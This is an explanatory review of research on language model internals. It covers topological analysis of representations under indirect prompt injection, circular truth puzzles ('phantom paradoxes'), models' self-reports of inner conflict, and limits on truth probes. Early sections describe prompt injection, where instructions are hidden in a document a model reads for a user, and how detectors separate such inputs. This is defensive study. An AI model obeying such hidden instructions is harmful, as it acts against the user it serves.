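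Swapping the labels in the examples usually lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy, by up to 21 percentage points. This suggests the model already associated the words with the right disturbances to some degree. Fornasiere and colleagues cannot explain where the association comes from, since the models' technical reports do not mention using either disturbance in training.

### Persistent homology

Research on hostile text has looked at the shape of whole clouds of representations, using a method called persistent homology. It describes a cloud at every scale at once and works as follows:

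1. Place a small ball around each point and let all the balls grow at the same rate.
2. When two balls touch, join their centres with a line. With balls of radius ε/2, this happens when the points are a distance ε apart.
3. When three points are all joined to one another, fill in the triangle between them.
4. Record the value of ε at which each connected group of points (a component) merges into another, and the values at which each loop appears and is filled in.

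Each component or loop becomes a bar that runs from its "birth" to its "death", and the set of bars is the cloud's barcode. For example, the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 are four separate components at ε = 0. At ε = 1 the sides appear, joining the corners into one component and creating a loop around the empty middle. At ε = 1.41 the diagonals appear, triangles fill the square and the loop dies. The barcode has three component bars from 0 to 1, one component bar that never ends, and one loop bar from 1 to 1.41.

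The barcode depends only on the distances between points, so rotating the whole cloud doesn't change it. Like MMD, it is also unaffected by which input produced which point.

The next comparison is between two clouds of eight points, both about 7.8 across at their widest. The first cloud consists of two such squares. The second square is 4 to the right of the first and 5 higher, so their nearest corners are 5 apart. The second cloud consists of the corners of a regular octagon with sides of length 3.

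| | Two small squares | One octagon |
|---|---|---|
| Average death of components | 1.57 | 3 |
| Number of loops | 2 | 1 |
| Birth of each loop | 1 | 3 |
| Death of each loop | 1.41 | 7.24 |

The octagon's points are farther from their neighbours, but its barcode is simpler, with one large loop instead of two small ones. A point cloud can therefore spread out and become "topologically compressed" at the same time, if compression means fewer features rather than a smaller size.

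### The shape of hostile inputs

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2026, first released in 2025), Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues report this kind of compression in language models. They studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads for someone else. For example, a user might ask a question about a web page that contains a hidden instruction to write some code as well.

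The inputs came from TaskTracker, a collection that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues built to train and test detectors for such attacks (*Get my drift?*, 2024). Its test set has 31,134 clean inputs and the same number with an injected task. Fay and colleagues analysed the last token's representations in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Phi-3, Mistral, Mixtral and Llama 3 families.

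A barcode for the full set would have taken too much computation, so they drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 clean representations and 64 of 4,096 hostile ones from each layer they examined. They reduced each subsample's barcode to 41 numbers. Of these, 35 are seven statistics (such as the mean, median and maximum) for each of five quantities: the deaths of components, and the births, deaths, lifetimes and birth-to-death ratios of loops. The other six are the number of bars, their total length and their entropy, computed separately for components and loops. Entropy is higher when the bars are closer in length.

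Fay and colleagues discarded numbers that largely repeated one another, then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell clean subsamples from hostile ones. It classified every test subsample correctly in every model. The hostile clouds typically had fewer loops, which formed at larger scales and lasted longer, and their components merged later. The table shows how many more loops the clean clouds had on average.

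| Layer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3 3.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 80 | 119 | 59 |
| 16 | 18 | 155 | 49 |
| 24 | 80 | 154 | 117 |
| 32 | 192 | 166 | −136 |

Fay and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across models, but some models deviate from it. In Phi-3 3.8B, the hostile clouds had more loops than the clean ones at the last layer. In Llama 3 70B, neither the hostile nor the clean clouds consistently had more loops. In Mixtral, the difference in lifetimes reversed at the last layer. The results were less uniform in models altered by further training.

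The paper's abstract describes the change as a collapse of the latent space (the space of representations). Other researchers use "collapse" for three kinds of failure, none of which has to occur here. The hostile points lie farther apart, so they are not merging. Clean and hostile inputs are easy to separate, and the barcodes do not test whether any older readout still works.

### Spread and shape

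Part of the pattern could come from spread alone. Multiplying every distance in a cloud by 2 would double the distances at which each loop is born and dies, and therefore its lifetime. It would not change the number of loops, their entropy or the ratio of birth to death. A hostile cloud that was merely larger would therefore also have later births and longer lifetimes, so the lower number of loops is better evidence of a different shape.

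Longer vectors can also make a cloud larger, but Fay and colleagues provide some evidence that length alone doesn't explain the difference between hostile and clean inputs. They subtracted the representation of the user's request alone from that of the full input, then compared the directions of the resulting vectors using cosine distance. In deeper layers, the hostile vectors usually pointed in more varied directions than the clean ones, but the reverse was true in the middle layers of Llama 3 70B.

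### Judging sets and judging single inputs

Fay and colleagues compared their topological classifier with linear classifiers trained on the raw representations. In the first layer of Mistral 7B, the topological classifier was 100 per cent accurate and a logistic regression was 87 per cent accurate. They conclude that the barcode summaries generally do better, particularly in early layers.

These accuracies are not comparable, because the linear classifiers labelled one input at a time, whereas the topological classifier labelled sets of 4,096 inputs that were either all clean or all hostile. A weak signal is much easier to detect in a large set. Suppose some measurement averages 0.1 standard deviations higher for hostile inputs. The best cut-off would classify 52 per cent of single inputs correctly. The average over 4,096 independent inputs has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so a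 cut-off on the averages would classify 99.9 per cent of sets correctly. A fair comparison could average the linear classifiers' scores over the same sets.

The subsamples also overlap heavily. Each holds about 13 per cent of the inputs in its condition, and about 45 of the 64 are used for training. If the researchers drew the subsamples at random from the whole collection, more than 99 per cent of the points in a test subsample also occurred in at least one training subsample. The perfect score shows that the two collections have different shapes, but it does not reliably indicate how well the classifier would do on new inputs. From the middle layers on, the linear classifiers on raw representations were already 100 per cent accurate on single inputs they had not seen.

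Unlike the first analysis, a second one examines one input at a time. It plots each unit as a point whose two coordinates are its activations in two successive layers, then computes the barcode of that plot. In Mistral 7B, the loops' total length was greater for clean inputs in early layers and greater for hostile ones from about layer 12. In Llama 3 8B the order reversed around layer 15 or later, and in Phi-3 3.8B it did not reverse. Shuffling the units removed the difference, so it depends on how individual units change between layers. Rotating the representations would change the results of this analysis but not those of the first.

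### Hostility, content or length

Each injected input contains an extra task. Adding thousands of different tasks could spread out the inputs' representations even if the model did not treat the tasks as instructions. Many of the tasks are harmless requests for code, which count as attacks only because they come from the document and not from the user.

The clean and hostile inputs also use different documents. Abdelnabi and colleagues took the clean test documents from HotPotQA, a set of questions that usually come with several paragraphs of text. They put most of the injected tasks into passages from another question set, SQuAD, and only 250 long attack prompts into HotPotQA documents. This suited their purpose, because injected inputs tended to be longer in the training data, and long clean documents in the test set could expose a detector that relied on length. Fay and colleagues, however,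 compared the two halves of the test set with each other, so the difference in documents is a possible cause of their result.

The SQuAD passages came from only 1,204 examples, so many hostile inputs must share a passage, which should bring their representations closer together. The variety of the injected tasks is therefore a more likely cause of the spread than the variety of the documents.

Ordinary text can also change the geometry of the last token's representations. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) compared passages that all ended in a full stop. The full stops' representations tended to vary along more dimensions when the preceding words were in normal order than when they were shuffled. In deeper layers, the distance between two full stops' representations increasingly reflected how much the model's next-token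 predictions differed. TaskTracker's inputs also end alike, with a request that the model list the tasks it is about to carry out. If the same relation holds there, more spread-out representations may only mean that the lists begin in more varied ways.

Fay and colleagues' ablations do not rule out these explanations. They varied the number and size of the subsamples and showed that the result does not depend on one choice of settings. Using a related measure of local spread, they also compared random halves of the clean inputs with each other, and random halves of the hostile inputs with each other. The differences were close to zero, so random sampling is not the cause. But any real difference between the clean and hostile inputs, including one in topic or length, would pass these tests.

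The measure of local spread takes each point's 30 nearest neighbours and divides their variance outside the main direction by their variance along it. In the middle layers of a Llama 3 model, this ratio was higher than for clean inputs when the model carried out or ignored the injected task, and lower when it refused. The geometry may therefore reflect how the model responds to an attack. But the injected tasks probably also differed between these groups, since models are more likely to refuse harmful requests than coding exercises.

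Abdelnabi and colleagues provide the best evidence on content, from a control they ran on their linear probes. They wrote clean documents that contained the same questions as the hostile ones but posed and answered them as part of the text, as in "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?" In Phi-3 3.8B, the probes' AUC fell to about 0.6 in the two earliest layers tested but stayed near 0.99 in the later ones. Early layers thus seem to encode mainly that a question is present, while later layers distinguish an instruction from a passing mention. Barcodes for these matched documents would show whether the loss of loops also depends on the instruction.

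Fay and colleagues ran one test on new attacks, from a public competition in which some entrants had tried to evade detectors that read activations. They had a language model write 100 clean counterparts and compared the two groups at layer 16 of Mistral 7B. The cloud of clean activations had 12 loops and the hostile cloud had 4. However, the clouds differed in size, because each distinct point begins as its own component and the clean barcode began with 64 components, compared with 50 for the hostile one. A smaller cloud tends to have fewer loops and wider gaps. Loops formed at a larger scale in the hostile cloud, but the gap between their median birth and median death was 1.3, compared with 2.2 in the clean cloud, which does not fit the claim that hostile inputs produce longer-lasting loops.

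## Language models on circular and paradoxical statements

A misspelled statement is usually still true or false, so researchers can check a probe's answer against the facts. They can't do this for the liar sentence ("This sentence is false"). However, some groups of statements refer to one another in a circle and still have exactly one consistent assignment of truth values. Researchers can use these groups to test how a language model handles circular claims about truth when a correct answer exists.

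### Grounded sentences

*Outline of a Theory of Truth* (Kripke, 1975) formally defines "grounded", a notion philosophers had previously used informally. Kripke imagines teaching the word "true" to someone who does not know it. The learner first judges sentences that do not mention truth, such as "snow is white". They can then judge "'snow is white' is true", then sentences about that sentence, and so on. A sentence is grounded if it gets a truth value at some stage of this process, and ungrounded otherwise.

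At each stage, the learner has to evaluate sentences whose parts may not have a value yet. Kripke uses rules from the logician Stephen Kleene:

- "Not P" is true if P is false, false if P is true, and unknown if P is unknown.
- "P and Q" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown.
- "P or Q" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown.

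Under these rules, giving one sentence a value never changes another sentence's existing value, so the set of sentences with values can only grow. The process ends when a stage adds no new sentences to the set.

Self-reference alone does not make a sentence ungrounded. Kripke gives the name "Jack" to the sentence "Jack is short", which is about its own length and is true. "Snow is white or this sentence is false" is also grounded, because its first half is true, which makes the whole sentence true. The liar and the truth-teller are both ungrounded, but only the liar is paradoxical in Kripke's sense, because one can consistently call the truth-teller either true or false. One can consistently call Kripke's sentence "either this sentence or its negation is true" true but not false, but it is still ungrounded because the learner's procedure never assigns it a truth value.

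A language model may need the surrounding text to determine whether a sentence is grounded, because the wording alone does not always show it. In Kripke's example, Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. Normally, checking those assertions would settle whether he is right. But suppose one of them is "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true," the rest are evenly split between true and false, and Jones has said nothing else about Watergate. Then both statements are paradoxical. If Jones's remark is true, so is Nixon's assertion about Jones, which means most of Nixon's assertions are not false and Jones's remark is false. If Jones's remark is false, so is Nixon's assertion about Jones, which means most of Nixon's assertions are false and Jones's remark is true.

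### A circular system with one solution

Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, gives an example with three utterances:

- A: B is true.
- B: C is false.
- C: A is false and B is true.

If a, b and c are their truth values, the system is consistent when

a = b
b = not c
c = (not a) and b

Replacing a with b in the last line gives c = (not b) and b, which is false whatever b is. So C is false, which makes B true and therefore A true. None of the other seven possible assignments works.

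Step-by-step evaluation, which Bae calls propagation, never finds this solution. Every utterance starts as unknown, and each round re-evaluates all of them using the previous round's values. In the first round, A takes B's value, which is unknown. B is the negation of an unknown, and C joins two unknowns with "and", so both stay unknown too. Because the first round changes nothing, later rounds can't either.

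Starting from a guess does not help. If all three utterances start as false, repeated re-evaluation changes the values of A, B and C to false, true, false; then true, true, true; then true, false, false; and then back to false, true, false. Every starting guess except the solution itself leads into this loop.

To build what Bae calls a grounded twin, one puts the utterances in some order and replaces each reference an utterance makes to itself or to a later utterance with that reference's value in the solution. In the order A, B, C, the replaced references are "B is true" in A and "C is false" in B. Both hold in the solution, so A and B each become the constant TRUE, and C stays the same. The solution is still true, true, false, but propagation now reaches it in two rounds.

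| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular system (A, B, C) | unknown, unknown, unknown | unknown, unknown, unknown | unknown, unknown, unknown |
| Grounded twin (A, B, C) | unknown, unknown, unknown | true, true, unknown | true, true, false |

The procedure can replace more references than it needs to. Here, replacing only B's reference would have broken every circle, and propagation would have finished in three rounds. A grounded twin is therefore also easier to solve than the circular system, which complicates comparing the two.

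### How Bae tested the models

Earlier experiments used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which speakers make claims about who is telling the truth. Language models often fail at them, but all the puzzles are circular, so researchers could not tell whether the circularity or the general difficulty caused the failures. To separate the two, Bae built 144 circular systems of four to six utterances. Bae asked the models about one utterance in each system and offered four answers: TRUE, FALSE, UNDERDETERMINED (it could be either) and INCONSISTENT (no assignment fits the whole system). Each answer was correct for 36 of the systems.

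The main analysis uses 56 core systems, each with exactly one solution. The correct answer is TRUE for 31 and FALSE for 25, so answering INCONSISTENT is always an error, which Bae calls a phantom paradox.

Besides its grounded twin, each circular system had a constraint twin, which has the same solution but lists conditions on named variables instead of mentioning truth. In the example above, "A: B is true" would become "A or not B" and "B or not A", and the whole system would take seven conditions. Propagation cannot solve a constraint twin, so a model has to search for an assignment that meets every condition. Bae also wrote the circular systems and grounded twins in a second wording, about registers that are on or off, to check whether the word "true" mattered.

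Bae also controlled for unfamiliar text. For each family of problems, Bae wrote 13 versions of the grounded twin that differed only in the names of the utterances, which were single letters or random strings of up to four letters. For each model, Bae looked for a version whose perplexity was within about 42 per cent of the circular system's and whose length was within about 16 per cent.

The four models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 11B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Each wrote a brief chain of reasoning and then its answer. If a response had no valid final answer, often because it exceeded the 4,096-token limit, Bae counted it as wrong but not as INCONSISTENT.

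### How often the models reported a contradiction

On average, the models called the core circular systems inconsistent 31.0 percentage points more often than their grounded twins (95 per cent confidence interval 25.9 to 36.2). The difference was 36.4 points for constraint twins and 37.1 points for the perplexity-matched controls. The effect was similar for true-or-false utterances (29.9 points) and on-or-off registers (32.1 points). The next table gives each model's percentages, calculated from Bae's counts.

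| Model | INCONSISTENT, circular | INCONSISTENT, grounded | INCONSISTENT, constraint | Correct, circular | Correct, grounded | Correct, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 17.0 | 70.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.4 | 43.8 | 23.2 | 16.1 | 37.5 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.8 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 30.4 | 83.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 12.5 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 64.3 | 98.2 | 30.4 |
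| Average | 45.3 | 14.3 | 8.9 | 32 | 72 | 18 |

The differences between circular systems and grounded twins were 57.1 points for Gemma, 43.8 for the larger Llama, and 11.6 for both the smaller Llama and Qwen. The smaller Llama's difference was not statistically significant. Qwen had a small difference because it solved most of the circular systems, while the smaller Llama had one because it also called many grounded twins inconsistent.

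The circular systems were harder than their grounded twins, so part of the difference could come from more wrong answers of every kind. This seems to be what happened in the smaller Llama. INCONSISTENT made up 66 per cent of its failures on circular systems and 70 per cent on grounded twins, so circularity did not make that label more likely when the model failed. In Gemma, the share rose from 15 per cent on grounded twins to 74 per cent on circular systems, and in the larger Llama it rose from 47 to 74 per cent. Qwen failed on only two grounded twins, too few for a comparison.

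The constraint twins are a better control for difficulty because they were even harder for the models than the circular systems. INCONSISTENT accounted for only 11 per cent of failures on the twins, compared with 62 per cent on circular systems. The most common wrong answer on the twins was UNDERDETERMINED. Difficulty alone therefore does not make these models report a contradiction.

### Unfamiliar text does not explain the errors

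Haller and colleagues linked the loss of truth signals in altered statements to higher perplexity. That explanation does not fit Bae's result, because the circular prompts had slightly lower per-token perplexity than the grounded ones in all four models.

The perplexity-matched comparison gives a difference of 37.1 points, but it repeats the comparison with grounded twins on the cases where Bae found a match. In 159 of those 171 cases, the matched control was the grounded twin itself, with its usual names. In the other 12, the models called neither the control nor the twin inconsistent. The average is higher mainly because Qwen, which made few such errors, supplied only 12 of the 171 cases. Giving the four models equal weight reduces the difference to about 33 points, close to the original 31.0.

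Low perplexity also does not mean that a model was trained on many similar problems. The text "B is true or C is false" is easy to predict word by word, but training data may contain few solvable circles of such sentences. It probably contains many discussions of the liar paradox. Models could have learned from those discussions to answer "contradiction" when truth claims form a circle, though Bae did not examine the models' training data.

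### A readiness to say "inconsistent"

Bae concludes that when propagation can't determine whether circular claims about truth are true or false, the models treat the circularity as a sign of contradiction. This shortcut correctly identifies the liar sentence as contradictory, but it gives the wrong answer for every circular system that has a solution.

The results for truly inconsistent systems support this view. The models called 64 per cent of them inconsistent in their circular form, but only 16 per cent when Bae rewrote them as constraints. The rewriting therefore reduced the use of the label by 48 percentage points where it was correct and by 36 points where it was wrong. The models were poor at telling contradictory systems from solvable ones in both formats, and the rewriting mostly changed how often they answered INCONSISTENT.

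Bae also gave the models ordinary constraint problems that had never been circular. Eight of these had no solution, so the correct answer was INCONSISTENT. In 32 trials across the four models, only Qwen gave that answer, and it did so three times. The low rate of phantom paradoxes on constraint twins may therefore come largely from a general tendency not to declare constraints unsolvable, which earlier researchers had also observed.

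The models' answers also depended little on whether repeated re-evaluation would reach the solution. In 15 of the 56 core systems, every starting guess leads to it, even though propagation from "unknown" never begins. For example, the one-sentence system "this sentence is true and this sentence is false" comes out false after one round, whether the starting guess is true or false. Gemma called 57 per cent of these 15 systems inconsistent, compared with 63 per cent of the remaining core systems and 4 per cent of the grounded twins. The larger Llama's figures were 43, 55 and 8 per cent.

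In the main data, every circular system is also ungrounded, so those results can't show which property matters. To separate the two, Bae wrote 64 self-referential items in natural language, some grounded and some not. The models called ungrounded items with a definite answer inconsistent 23.4 points more often than grounded items with the same answer. The difference was 37.5 points when the correct answer was FALSE but only 9.4 when it was TRUE. An ungrounded sentence that must be false tends to contain what looks like an ordinary contradiction, as the one-sentence example above does. The models may have reacted to that apparent contradiction rather than to the lack of grounding, and Bae acknowledges that these items do not separate the two.

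A benchmark that contains only real paradoxes would not detect phantom paradoxes. ParaSuite, which Chen and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026, tests whether models can identify and explain the contradiction in a paradox. It tests behaviour, as do Bae's four-way questions. Bae recommends that such tests also include solvable circular systems and their grounded twins, because a model could otherwise score well by answering "paradox" whenever statements about truth refer to one another.

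### Reading the answer before the model writes

Bae also looked for the correct answer in the models' residual stream at the last token of the question, when the model had read the whole system but had not begun to reason in writing. For each layer, Bae computed a truth direction from 64 true and 64 false arithmetic statements, such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70". From a point about a quarter to half of the way through each model onwards, the directions separated new true arithmetic statements from false ones with an AUC of at least 0.90. Bae then used each model's best layer for arithmetic to read the answers to the logic problems.

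For grounded twins in the true-or-false wording, this direction separated problems whose answer was TRUE from those whose answer was FALSE with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.85, depending on the model. For circular systems, the AUC was 0.44 to 0.51, no better than guessing.

To compare each system with its twin, Bae computed a resolution score, which measures how far a representation leans towards the correct answer. If w is the truth direction at a layer, b the midpoint between the average projections of true and false arithmetic statements, and s the typical spread within each group, then

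resolution score = ± (h·w − b) / s

with a plus sign when the answer is TRUE and a minus sign when it is FALSE. The average was 0.31 higher for grounded twins than for circular systems. The difference was significant in every model, but at 0.67 it was much larger in Gemma than in the others, where it ranged from 0.17 to 0.21.

This difference came almost entirely from problems whose grounded twins need only one round of propagation. In 27 of the 56 families, the constants in the queried utterance determine its value in the first round, as with A and B in the twin above. In the other 29, propagation takes two to four rounds, as with C.

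| | One round | Two to four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AUC in grounded twins | 0.84 to 0.95 | 0.36 to 0.71 |
| Resolution score, twin minus circular | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Extra INCONSISTENT answers on circular systems | 31.0 points | 31.0 points |

The two groups differ greatly in the first two rows and not at all in the third, so the probe's failure to find an answer cannot by itself explain the phantom paradoxes. Bae made this split after seeing the data, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

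The one-round result may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can recognise the value of a queried utterance that reads "TRUE and TRUE" without using the rest of the system. Successful readings in these families therefore show that the models had evaluated one short expression by the end of the question, not that they had solved a network of references.

### Other changes inside the models

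If a model failed to converge on an answer, its late layers might keep changing the representation more than usual. Bae measured the size of each layer's change relative to the representation's length, ‖h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ)‖ / ‖h(ℓ)‖, and averaged it over the last third of each model's layers. Circular systems and their grounded twins differed by 0.0001, which was not significant. The differences were small in both wordings and had opposite signs. When Bae left out the final layer's step, the change was slightly smaller for circular systems.

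Bae had also expected the models to spread their attention in more varied ways on circular systems. Bae measured this variety as the effective rank of the attention patterns from the prompt's last 32 tokens, divided by 32. It was 0.0009 lower for circular systems, or about 0.03 of one pattern out of 32. This difference was statistically significant but tiny, and the opposite of what Bae had expected. The smaller Llama did show the expected increase.

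A classifier could still distinguish circular systems from their grounded twins. Bae gave it 15 numbers per problem, covering resolution scores, layer changes and attention ranks at different depths. It used the differences in these numbers between the two members of a pair to predict which one was circular. It reached an AUC of 0.98 to 1.00 when trained and tested on different families within one model. The score may reflect a difference in the texts rather than paradox, since one contains references where the other contains constants.

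Bae then trained the classifier on three models at a time and tested it on the fourth. The AUC was 0.98 for the larger Llama and 0.96 for Qwen, but 0.32 for the smaller Llama and 0.05 for Gemma. The differences that the classifier had learned from the other models were therefore reversed in Gemma. For example, attention rank at the earliest depth was higher for circular systems in Gemma but lower in both Llamas.

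The reversal depends on how Bae scaled the numbers. When the scaling used only the training models' data, the AUC rose to 0.62 for Gemma and 0.69 for the smaller Llama, and fell to 0.85 for the larger Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Neither set of results supports a universal detector of circular statements, but the second set gives no reason to think that Gemma represents circularity in the opposite way to other models.

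### An unreadable answer is not disorder

The constraint twins are evidence against reading the chance-level AUC on circular systems as a sign that paradox-like input disrupts a model's representations. The twins' answers were about as hard to read, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.60, and their resolution scores did not differ significantly from those of the circular systems. Yet the models called only 8.9 per cent of the twins inconsistent, compared with 45.3 per cent of the circular systems. If an unreadable answer meant a confused internal state that led to verdicts of contradiction, the models should have called many more of the twins inconsistent.

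The probe could not read Qwen's answers on circular systems, but Qwen went on to solve 64.3 per cent of them. It must therefore still have had the information it needed when it began to write. Most likely, the answer did not exist yet at the end of the question, and Qwen worked it out in its written reasoning. Bae suggests the same for problems that take several rounds of propagation.

The probe was also trained on arithmetic and never retrained on logic problems, and Bae notes that a model could represent the answer in a different form. Retraining the probe would take far more than 56 systems, since each representation has thousands of numbers, but researchers could use a program to generate thousands of circular systems. They could then train probes on these systems and apply them at successive points in the model's written reasoning. If the answer became readable just before the model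 stated it, the original probe would have failed because it was applied too early.

Even a better probe might not predict individual verdicts, because they were too unstable for any measurement taken before the reasoning starts to predict reliably. Bae ran the prompts in batches, and the models' 16-bit arithmetic rounds slightly differently depending on the batch. A tiny difference can change one token and then the rest of the reasoning. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time, only 175 received the same verdict. In an earlier check, 41 of 64 did. The average effect was more stable, at 30.5 points in the larger rerun and 27.3 for the same prompts in batches. Within the circular systems, representations that preceded an INCONSISTENT answer leaned less towards the correct answer in Qwen and the larger Llama, about equally in the smaller Llama, and more in Gemma.

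These results come from four open models, tested with English prompts in a single format. Bae notes that closed models, or models trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles, may behave differently. Qwen's results already show that the error is not inevitable. The internal measurements are correlational, because Bae did not alter any activations to see whether the verdicts would change.

### Asking models about inner conflict

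Researchers have also asked models how paradoxes affect them. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) gave 50 paradoxical tasks to models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Each task ended by asking the model to reflect on how far the puzzle influenced "any internal sense of conflict or dissonance, if at all".

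In some conversations, the model first received an instruction to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. In others, it first received a request to write about the Roman Empire or a request for ideas about consciousness, and in the rest it went straight to the task. A language model then scored each reflection from 1 (no first-person felt state) to 5 (a rich felt state with explicit awareness of present attention, effort or conflict). Scores were highest after the self-focusing prompt, followed by no prompt, the consciousness prompt and the Roman Empire prompt.

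The judge was told to ignore how the model handled the puzzle. A model could get a 5 for describing a vivid feeling of tension even if it explained the puzzle badly, and would get a 1 if it correctly explained why the task was impossible but reported no inner conflict. The score measures how the model describes itself, which can vary without any difference in how it represents the contradiction.

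The experiment also did not test the effect of paradox. Every condition used the same 50 tasks, and only the opening prompt changed. Testing whether paradoxes lead to more reports of conflict would have required comparable tasks without a contradiction, just as Bae paired each circular system with a matching grounded one. Most of the tasks required incompatible things, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while confirming that this is false, or finding a married bachelor without changing the meaning of either word. These tasks were not circular, and a model can recognise that they are impossible without evaluating any sentence that refers to its own truth.

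Berg and colleagues acknowledge that their results on closed models are behavioural and can't rule out training artefacts or sophisticated simulation. They altered activations in Llama 3.3 70B by strengthening or weakening features associated with deception and role play, but in that experiment they asked the model whether it was conscious and did not use the paradoxes. They did not measure distances, clusters or truth directions in representations of paradoxical text.

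Self-reports are more informative when researchers know the right answer. Fornasiere and colleagues, for example, knew which sentence they had disturbed and could check the model's answer. Researchers have no comparable way to check reports of inner conflict. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) notes that earlier studies of self-reports had not measured whether a model gives the same report when asked again. It compared repeated answers and found them less stable after self-referential prompts than after unanswerable philosophical questions or questions with a known answer.

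## Why no truth probe can be right about every sentence

Bae's truth probe could not read the answers to circular problems, but a better probe, or one applied later in the model's reasoning, might have succeeded. However, no probe that labels every sentence true or false can be right about all of them, because one can always write a sentence about its own label from the probe that the probe must get wrong.

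### The argument step by step

Abel Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction* (2026), uses the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." Call it D. The argument has four premises:

1. The probe gives every sentence one of two verdicts, TRUE or FALSE.
2. The language can name the probe and describe its verdicts.
3. A sentence can refer to itself.
4. A sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes them.

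The probe's verdict on D can only be TRUE or FALSE, and either one is wrong. If the verdict is TRUE, then D is false, because D states that the probe's verdict on it is FALSE. If the verdict is FALSE, then D is true, because it describes the verdict correctly.

The argument applies to any probe, linear or non-linear, at any layer. It also applies to a model's written answers, and to a person who must reply yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?" So the argument is not evidence against truth directions in particular, despite the title of Jansma's post.

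D resembles the liar sentence, but it is grounded in Kripke's sense because it is about a program's output, which anyone can check by running the program. A contradiction arises only if we also assume that the probe is always right, so that assumption is false and D has an ordinary truth value.

A different probe can therefore judge D correctly. If the first probe labels D false, researchers can train a second one with D among its true examples. But they can write a new sentence about the second probe, which that probe must get wrong. Each probe also has infinitely many such sentences, because adding "and 2 + 2 = 4" to D produces another one.

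### Tarski's theorem and its conditions

The logician Alfred Tarski proved a general result of this kind in the 1930s. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states it for the language of arithmetic, which describes whole numbers. No formula True(x) in that language satisfies, for every sentence φ,

True(⌜φ⌝) holds exactly when φ holds

where ⌜φ⌝ is a number that encodes φ. The proof constructs a sentence L that is equivalent to "not True(⌜L⌝)". If the formula existed, L would hold exactly when it did not hold. Weaver (2025), in *Truth and meaningfulness*, finds the result unsurprising, because the formula would have to be right even about sentences that contain it.

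Arithmetic has no word for "this", so L has to refer to itself through its code number. An English sentence can also refer to itself without "this", as in this example adapted from the philosopher W. V. Quine: "Gets the score FALSE when preceded by its own quotation" gets the score FALSE when preceded by its own quotation. Putting the quoted phrase after its own quotation produces the whole sentence, so the sentence is about itself.

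A trained network easily meets some of the theorem's conditions. The theorem covers any test for truth that the language can define, and arithmetic can define the output of any computer program. A network and its probe together form a program with fixed weights, so they cannot classify every sentence of arithmetic correctly as true or false.

However, an arithmetical version of D would have to contain a full definition of the probe and the network. For a model with 4 billion weights, such a sentence would presumably be far too long for the model to process. An English version can be short because it uses a name for the probe, such as "the truth probe". But its truth then depends on which probe the name refers to, and the network may have no information about that.

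The theorem also assumes that every sentence has a fixed meaning and exactly one of two truth values. Many English sentences, such as "France is hexagonal", do not. A probe has no settled answer to match for these sentences, even without self-reference. But D meets this assumption once the probe and its cut-off are specified.

### A small test on a real model

Jansma tried the argument on Qwen3.5-4B. The probe projected sentences' representations onto a mass-mean truth direction and used logistic regression to turn the projections into scores between 0 and 1. After fitting on 120 labelled sentences, it correctly classified 94 per cent of 36 others, with an AUC of 0.98. Its only errors were on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five".

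Jansma describes the probe's scores on diagonal sentences like D as "all over the place", but the probe handled harmless self-reference, such as "This sentence is written in English." Jansma presents the test as a very small toy example. It covers one model and one probe, and with 36 sentences, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the accuracy is about 82 to 98 per cent.

The argument implies only that the probe will be wrong about each diagonal sentence, so the scattered scores do not confirm it. The probe would still be wrong about each one if they all scored 0.1. The scores may be scattered simply because the text gives the model no information about the probe's output.

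Two controls would help test this. "The truth probe's score for 'Paris is in France' evaluates to FALSE" has the same unusual subject but does not refer to itself. "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to TRUE" refers to itself, but either verdict would be correct. If the scores for both controls were as scattered as those for the paradoxical sentences, the scatter could not be due to the lack of a correct verdict.

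### Degrees of truth

One way to avoid the liar paradox is to let truth come in degrees from 0 to 1. If a sentence has degree x, its negation has degree 1 − x. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", must then satisfy x = 1 − x, so its degree is one half.

The same method works for any self-referring sentence whose degree of truth is a continuous function f of itself. A consistent degree is a fixed point, where f(x) = x. The difference f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0, because f is never negative, and at most 0 when x = 1, because f never exceeds 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal 0 for some x from 0 to 1, and that x is a fixed point. For example, if a sentence true to degree x is "very true" to degree x², then "This sentence is not very true" must satisfy x = 1 − x², so its degree is about 0.62.

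The theory's drawback is that it cannot allow sharp statements about degrees of truth. Jansma gives the example of a sentence stating that its own truth score is less than 0.5. If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is completely true and should score 1; otherwise it is completely false and should score 0. In both cases the score it should have differs from the score it has, so no score is consistent. Researchers make sharp statements of this kind whenever they apply a cut-off to a probe.

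A probe that gives scores between 0 and 1 does not necessarily measure degrees of truth, as Jansma notes. A logistic regression gives a score of 0.5 when a representation lies on its boundary, which usually means that the probe cannot separate the classes there. Because the score is a definite number, the sentence "This probe's score for this sentence is below 0.5" is either true or false, so the diagonal argument applies to it unchanged.

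### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

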